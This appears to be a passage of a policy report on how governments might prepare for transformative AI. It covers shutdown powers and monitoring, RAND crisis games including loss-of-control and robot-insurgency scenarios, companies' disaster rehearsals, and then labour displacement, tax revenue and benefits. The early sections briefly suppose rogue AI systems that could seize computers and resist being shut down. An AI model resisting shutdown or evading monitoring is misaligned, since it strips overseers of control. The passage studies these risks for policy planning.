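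Shutdown powers can also undermine mandatory reporting, because a company that expects a report to trigger a shutdown has a reason to delay the report or understate the incident. Having one office receive early warnings and another issue orders might help, although the warnings would still have to reach the second office in time.

Government orders have the least effect on copies of AI models outside the government's reach. According to an Axios report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a hacker from China allegedly used AI tools, including Chinese models, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. An American order to an American company would not have disabled the Chinese models. People can already download many open-weight models, according to the same report, and most cybersecurity professionals see using AI against rogue AI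 as the only solution.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates rejects the focus on kill switches because AI can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, Giella reports. He would rather require monitoring. Monitoring has to come first, since nobody can order a shutdown of something they haven't noticed. But building a shutdown mechanism and testing it on a live service takes time, so waiting until AI can resist would be risky. The case for standing powers to order a shutdown is strongest for large models that run on a company's own servers, where an order would work. For downloadable models, spending money on detection and on defending power grids and hospitals would probably do more than shutdown powers.

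### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND tests crisis planning with role-playing games. Players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. A facilitator playing the national security adviser presents an immediate crisis that also signals larger changes in AI, and the players discuss what to recommend. RAND has also used games to study economic disruption.

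| Games | Number and dates | What players faced |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs, report published October 2025 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then an American company claims to have reached it and asks for government support |
| Loss-of-control synthesis | 26 games, June 2025 to February 2026 | One of five scenarios: Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Business and Civil Society, or one about energy and geopolitics in Korea |
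| Societal Warfare | 7 two-hour games, June 2025 to April 2026 | A Chinese influence campaign exploits anger about AI and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure |

Players repeatedly lacked a trusted way to check technical claims. In *Two Moonshots*, they had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had built AGI. Predd and colleagues report that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players most worried about China wanted to speed up American AI or slow China's, while those most worried about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

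In *Societal Warfare*, players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage overlapped. They also found that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* adds that hostile messages worked even when they were unconvincing, because their targets already distrusted the government and AI companies. Crisis communication therefore depends partly on trust that officials earned earlier.

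Another recurring demand was for plans written in advance. The *Societal Warfare* report recommends playbooks for incidents and partnerships with AI developers before a crisis. Players in another game, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), also wanted a detailed response plan, rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, and more resilient infrastructure. The RAND synthesis of 26 games collects the capabilities and playbooks players thought they would need if technical control, economic stability and public trust were all at risk.

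The games are much better evidence about missing plans than about how a crisis would unfold. RAND wrote the scenarios, including what China and the AI systems did, so the games can't show how likely those actions are. The players in *Societal Warfare* included former federal officials, but also law students, academics and RAND's own researchers. None faced real voters or casualties, and two hours is short for a crisis that might last weeks. Playing similar scenarios many times also isn't the same as observing many crises.

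If former officials in an exercise can't decide which agency should lead, serving officials may struggle too. That evidence needs checking, because the players may not know about classified plans or powers that agencies already have. Planners could take each ability the players found missing, find out whether the government has it, and test it against other scenarios, as in capability-based planning.

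### The companies' exercises

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also privately rehearsed for the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI event, according to the Axios report of October 2026. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams practise a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

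Some security professionals think the worst warnings are exaggerated. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet "far-fetched". Insiders know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they aren't necessarily good at predicting when a disaster will happen.

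The reported planning concentrates on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws written after a disaster. This could give legislators useful technical advice, but it won't show whether a company can shut down its most widely used model without disrupting the hospitals and banks that rely on it. To find out, a company would have to work with CISA to practise moving some of those customers to a backup while officials from outside the company watched.

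## Preparing for lost work and a changed tax base

Paid work could disappear over several years without any single day on which a minister had to act, unlike an AI emergency, in which officials might have hours to decide what to do. The taxes that fund unemployment benefits could shrink at the same time. A finance ministry preparing for transformative AI therefore needs signals that appear early enough to act on, and a way to raise money that doesn't depend on most people earning wages.

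### Economic signals and how late they appear

Four changes in economic statistics would suggest that AI was transforming an economy. The timings in the table are rough, and a sudden advance could bring several changes at once.

| Signal | When it would probably show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses concentrated in work that AI can do | Within months, in payroll records | Remote work, interest rates, the end of a hiring boom |
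| Unemployment rising while output grows | A year or two after firms start replacing people | A slow recovery from a recession |
| A falling labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers | After several years | Offshoring, weaker competition between firms |
| Growth far above trend | Last, unless the jump is very large | A rebound from a slump |

Growth is a slow signal because it normally varies so much from year to year. Suppose output normally grows by 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If AI raised average growth to 3%, statisticians would need about 16 years of data before the new average was two standard errors above the old one. A jump to 10% would stand out in the first year. Labour's share of income also moves slowly. If it fell by one percentage point a year, it would take 15 years to drop from 60% to 45%, and the first few points could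 look like an ordinary fluctuation.

Unemployment figures are quicker but can miss part of the loss. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models AI systems competing with people for the same vacancies. In its model, when AI is much cheaper than people, about 60% of the lost jobs come from layoffs and the rest from reduced hiring. As AI's cost approaches a human's, layoffs stop and all displacement comes from reduced hiring, so a count of layoffs would miss it. The total number of jobs lost depends on how much more customers buy when AI makes products cheaper. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points if they buy little more, and hardly at all if they buy a lot more.

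Employers' explanations for layoffs are a weak guide to how many jobs AI is eliminating. American employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 layoffs in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025, according to Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*. But the management scholar Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2026) that, from what he hears, AI is mainly an excuse for cuts that companies want to make anyway.

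Early signals can also exaggerate net job losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) examines why job losses appear before job creation, using American data that separate established firms from those that entered after 1978. Each wave of entrants kept about 80% of its initial jobs, so new employment grew gradually as waves accumulated. A government that watched only established employers would see the losses at once and miss many of the jobs that later replaced them.

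### What has happened to young workers

The main evidence that AI is already displacing people concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of a job's tasks language models could take over or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

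This gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, even though departures from exposed jobs fell. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist their own work. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs, so there is no sign of economy-wide displacement.

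Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. When they adjust for how many people in each occupation have degrees, the decline in the most exposed fifth of jobs, relative to the least exposed, halves from 18% to 9%. The adjustment may remove a decline that AI didn't cause, or it may hide part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, so part of the later fall was a return to normal, but the fall continued for more than three years after the boom had reversed.

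A larger problem is that the gap is much smaller in official data. From 2022 to 2024, it was 2.2 percentage points in a national survey, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they estimated the effects separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. Because the same office jobs tend to score high on both, they also estimated the two effects together. The remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable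 from zero. They suggest that firms hire fewer beginners because supervising and teaching them is harder remotely.

Cappelli objects that the study measures remote work only indirectly, although one of its tests uses advertisements that explicitly offered remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to their payroll data and still found an AI effect. They also found the pattern in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The economist David Deming favours the remote-work explanation because junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. He also argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work broke routine office jobs into pieces that a machine can handle. If he is right, the two causes may be hard to separate even with better data.

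Unemployment figures give less support to the AI explanation. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at June, July and August 2026, because they think 2026 may be the first year in which AI was used widely enough at work to detect an effect. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but fall outside the official definition of unemployment adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there is still no significant increase. The study does not rule out larger effects later, as TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* notes.

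Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.7% in June, compared with 4.1% for all workers, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. EPI's *Class of 2026* takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the main cause.

The 19% gap and the missing spike can both be real. In November 2022, about 57% of employed 22- to 25-year-olds worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so an 11% fall in those occupations removed about 6% of the age group's jobs. Growth in other occupations replaced most of these jobs, and the group's total employment fell by only 1.9%. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but becomes a care worker adds to the gap without ever being unemployed.

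The evidence therefore indicates that entry-level hiring has weakened in exposed jobs, with AI as a plausible but unproven cause. The cause matters more for policies to restore hiring than for income support, which jobless graduates need either way. If the cause is remote work, better management of junior staff could fix much of the problem. If it is AI, Lambert and Schindler think more dramatic remedies would be needed.

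### How a falling labour share cuts revenue

Governments tax work more heavily than they tax capital income, such as profits, interest and rent. If a country taxes labour income at 25% and capital income at 15%, then

revenue / output = 0.25 × labour share + 0.15 × (1 − labour share)

With a labour share of 60%, revenue is 21% of output. If the share falls to 45%, revenue falls to 19.5%. To collect as much money as before, the country needs output to be 7.7% higher than it would otherwise be (21/19.5). If AI raised growth from 2% to 5% a year, output would reach that level in a little over two and a half years.

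The loss equals the fall in the labour share multiplied by the difference between the two tax rates. Here the loss is 15 points times 10%, or 1.5% of output. If the rates were equal, there would be no loss. The table shows how far the result depends on the difference in rates and on other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Revenue before | Revenue after | Extra output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
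| None | 21% | 19.5% | 7.7% |
| Capital tax of 20% | 23% | 22.25% | 3.4% |
| Capital tax of 5% | 17% | 14% | 21.4% |
| The additional capital income goes abroad untaxed | 21% | 17.25% | 21.7% |
| Benefits cost another 3% of the original output | 21% | 19.5% | 23.1% |

A country without a leading AI company should worry most about the fourth case, as in the British scenario, where much of the profit leaves the country. The fifth matters everywhere, because a government whose revenue had recovered could still be short of money if many more people needed help. Workers' earnings would also recover later than tax revenue. Output would have to rise by a third before workers' 45% share equalled their previous total earnings.

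The example leaves out taxes on spending, which would recover some of the loss when owners of capital spend their profits. It also changes only the labour share. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), a RAND working paper, finds that the effect on American revenue depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and how companies price AI. A monopolist makes large profits that the government can tax. If competition pushes AI's price down to its cost, customers benefit from lower prices, but falling prices could make federal debt harder to repay. According to the paper, labour provides 84% of federal revenue, compared with 71% in the example before the change.

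### Taxing something other than wages

Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider how to tax an economy in which machines can do nearly all economically valuable work. In the first of two stages they describe, AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue. These taxes reach people who live off profits, but they take a larger share of income from poor households, who spend nearly all they earn, so a government would probably need to return some of the money to them.

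In the second stage, autonomous AGI systems produce most of the value and absorb a growing share of resources themselves. Human consumption might then be too small a part of the economy to tax. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing the AGI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. If an AI sector worth 100 grows by 10% a year untaxed, a government that takes all the growth collects 10 every year. One that takes half collects only 5 in the first year, but the sector keeps growing by 5% a year, and after about 15 years the tax raises more than 10 annually. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value money now over money later.

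The same reasoning helps with proposals to tax robots, computing or tokens. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends that governments distinguish services that people consume from capital that firms use to produce something else. A tax on tokens used for entertainment works like a sales tax, but the same tax on tokens used for drug research would discourage an investment that could make everyone richer. However, a tax office can't easily tell from a token what someone used it for. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though according to the disclosure in *Public finance in the age of AI*, the company had no input into the analysis.

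Taxing AI profits directly is simpler, but companies can move profits between countries. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes extending the OECD's work on a global minimum corporate tax, with higher rates for the most profitable digital companies. The countries where those companies are based would have to cooperate, and they have the most to gain from refusing.

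### Benefits, retraining and shared ownership

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund and social programmes that respond quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The Decoder reports that it also proposes higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay. OpenAI argues that access to AI should be as basic to economic participation as literacy or electricity, a principle that could also bring the company many customers.

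OpenAI has an interest in how governments answer these questions, and its paper leaves the costly details open. YLH, a critical online commentary, notes that the paper sets neither a corporate tax rate nor a compulsory contribution from AI companies to the fund. The ideas still deserve consideration because independent researchers have proposed similar measures, but OpenAI's support for them is little evidence of what it would be willing to pay.

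| Response | Works best if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits that expand automatically | Displacement is faster than legislation | Someone has to choose a reliable measure |
| Retraining | Other occupations are still hiring | AI may learn the new job first |
| Taxes on capital or automation | Profits stay in the country | Firms may invest less or move profits |
| Public wealth fund | The government buys assets before AI profits raise their price | The fund takes years to build |
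| Basic income | Most people can no longer earn a living | It is very expensive while most people still work |

Benefits that expand automatically need a trigger, and YLH asks who would define the displacement measure and set the threshold. The choice of measure matters because results differ across the employment studies. The payroll data for 2022 to 2024 would have triggered a law that expanded benefits when the gap for young workers reached 10%, but the national survey for the same years showed a gap far below that threshold.

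The United States already has an automatic trigger for extending unemployment benefits, though it wasn't designed for AI. A state must offer up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when claims average at least 5% of insured jobs over 13 weeks and are at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. Officials don't have to settle whether AI caused the job losses, since people laid off in an ordinary recession need the money too. However, the trigger responds only to people who qualify for benefits. A graduate who has never been hired usually can't claim, so the trigger would miss the kind of displacement that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report.

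Cash may not replace everything a job provides. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets*, which favours direct payments to displaced workers, notes that employers are the largest source of health insurance for Americans under 65. A benefit that replaced only lost wages could leave a family without health insurance.

Retraining is the cheapest response for the government if it works, because the worker goes back to paying tax. It suits displacement that is slow and confined to a few occupations. Otherwise, someone who spends two years qualifying for another office job may find that AI can do that job too. Manual trades look safer for now, but ARI's *Proactively Developing and Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* (2025) warns that AI-powered robots could disrupt the labour market even more than generative AI.

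A public wealth fund would give citizens a share of AI profits regardless of who earned them. To pay out 1% of national output a year from a 4% return, it would need assets worth a quarter of annual national output. A government that waited until AI had transformed the economy would pay higher prices for those assets, because the prices would already reflect investors' expectations. Starting early is also risky, because the fund would lose money if AI companies turned out to be overvalued.

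Everyone gets a basic income, so the government doesn't have to measure who has been displaced by AI. But paying every person 10% of average output per head costs 10% of output, or nearly half of all revenue in the tax example. If AI had displaced 5% of the population, paying the same amount only to them would cost 0.5% of output. A basic income makes more sense later, when so many people have lost their wages that checking who qualifies saves little. By then the government would need a tax base other than wages to pay for it.

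### RAND's economic games

Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) at RAND combined the results of 26 role-playing games about economic disruption, run between April 2025 and May 2026 with the "Day After" method. Games typically lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players, including former officials, business leaders and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining, unemployment systems or job programmes could respond. They also expected income tax revenue to shrink as demand for public spending rose sharply.

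Players thought that adopting AI quickly to keep pace with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down risked losing economic ground. They also feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight, which would make it harder to collect the taxes that fund government programs.

Shenk and colleagues recommend monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency fiscal tools in advance, which would take effect when displacement crosses set thresholds. They also want governments to test shorter working weeks, a basic income, national service and more care work before a crisis. Trials would show whether a payment system can enrol people quickly, but a small, temporary trial can't show how a whole country would behave if the payments were permanent.

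As with RAND's other games, the players' warnings can't show how fast AGI would displace workers. Some of the games may also appear in RAND's loss-of-control synthesis, which covers an overlapping period and includes a Business and Civil Society scenario too, so adding the two totals of 26 could overstate how many separate exercises support the conclusions.

### What governments have set up

Britain launched a cross-government AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026. Markson (2026), in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, reports that its tasks included timely advice on when new policies should take effect, with a panel from business and trade unions to support it. In June the unit became part of a new AI Economics Institute, run jointly by the Treasury and the technology department and chaired by the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson. In July ministers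 created the post of Minister for the Future of Work, according to IFOW, a research institute on work.

The UK's AI Economics Institute will study productivity, jobs and growth under a range of scenarios. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), more than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and LinkedIn provides data on changing skills. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to collaborate. Usage data from AI companies could show automation before it appears in employment figures, but each company sees only its own customers and chooses what to share.

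The institute does not set policy, and its founding document contains no automatic trigger, so nobody is required to act on its findings, just as nobody is required to act on AISI's test results.

In the United States, public bodies already collect some of the necessary data. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks unemployment among recent graduates, and its analysis linked the rise among young graduates to remote work, not AI, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, but it changed the question in November 2025. A rule tied to that survey would have needed a way to distinguish a real rise in adoption from the effect of the new wording.

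Britain may be able to build a better measure from tax records. Employers report their payrolls to the tax authority each time they pay staff, so these records could show a fall in hiring among young people who never appear in the benefit system. The institute plans to work with the tax authority and the national statistics office on what data they could release for research. A law could then require the Treasury to publish a response within a month whenever hiring of young people in exposed jobs fell by a set amount. The law could reserve automatic payments for a broader rise in unemployment.
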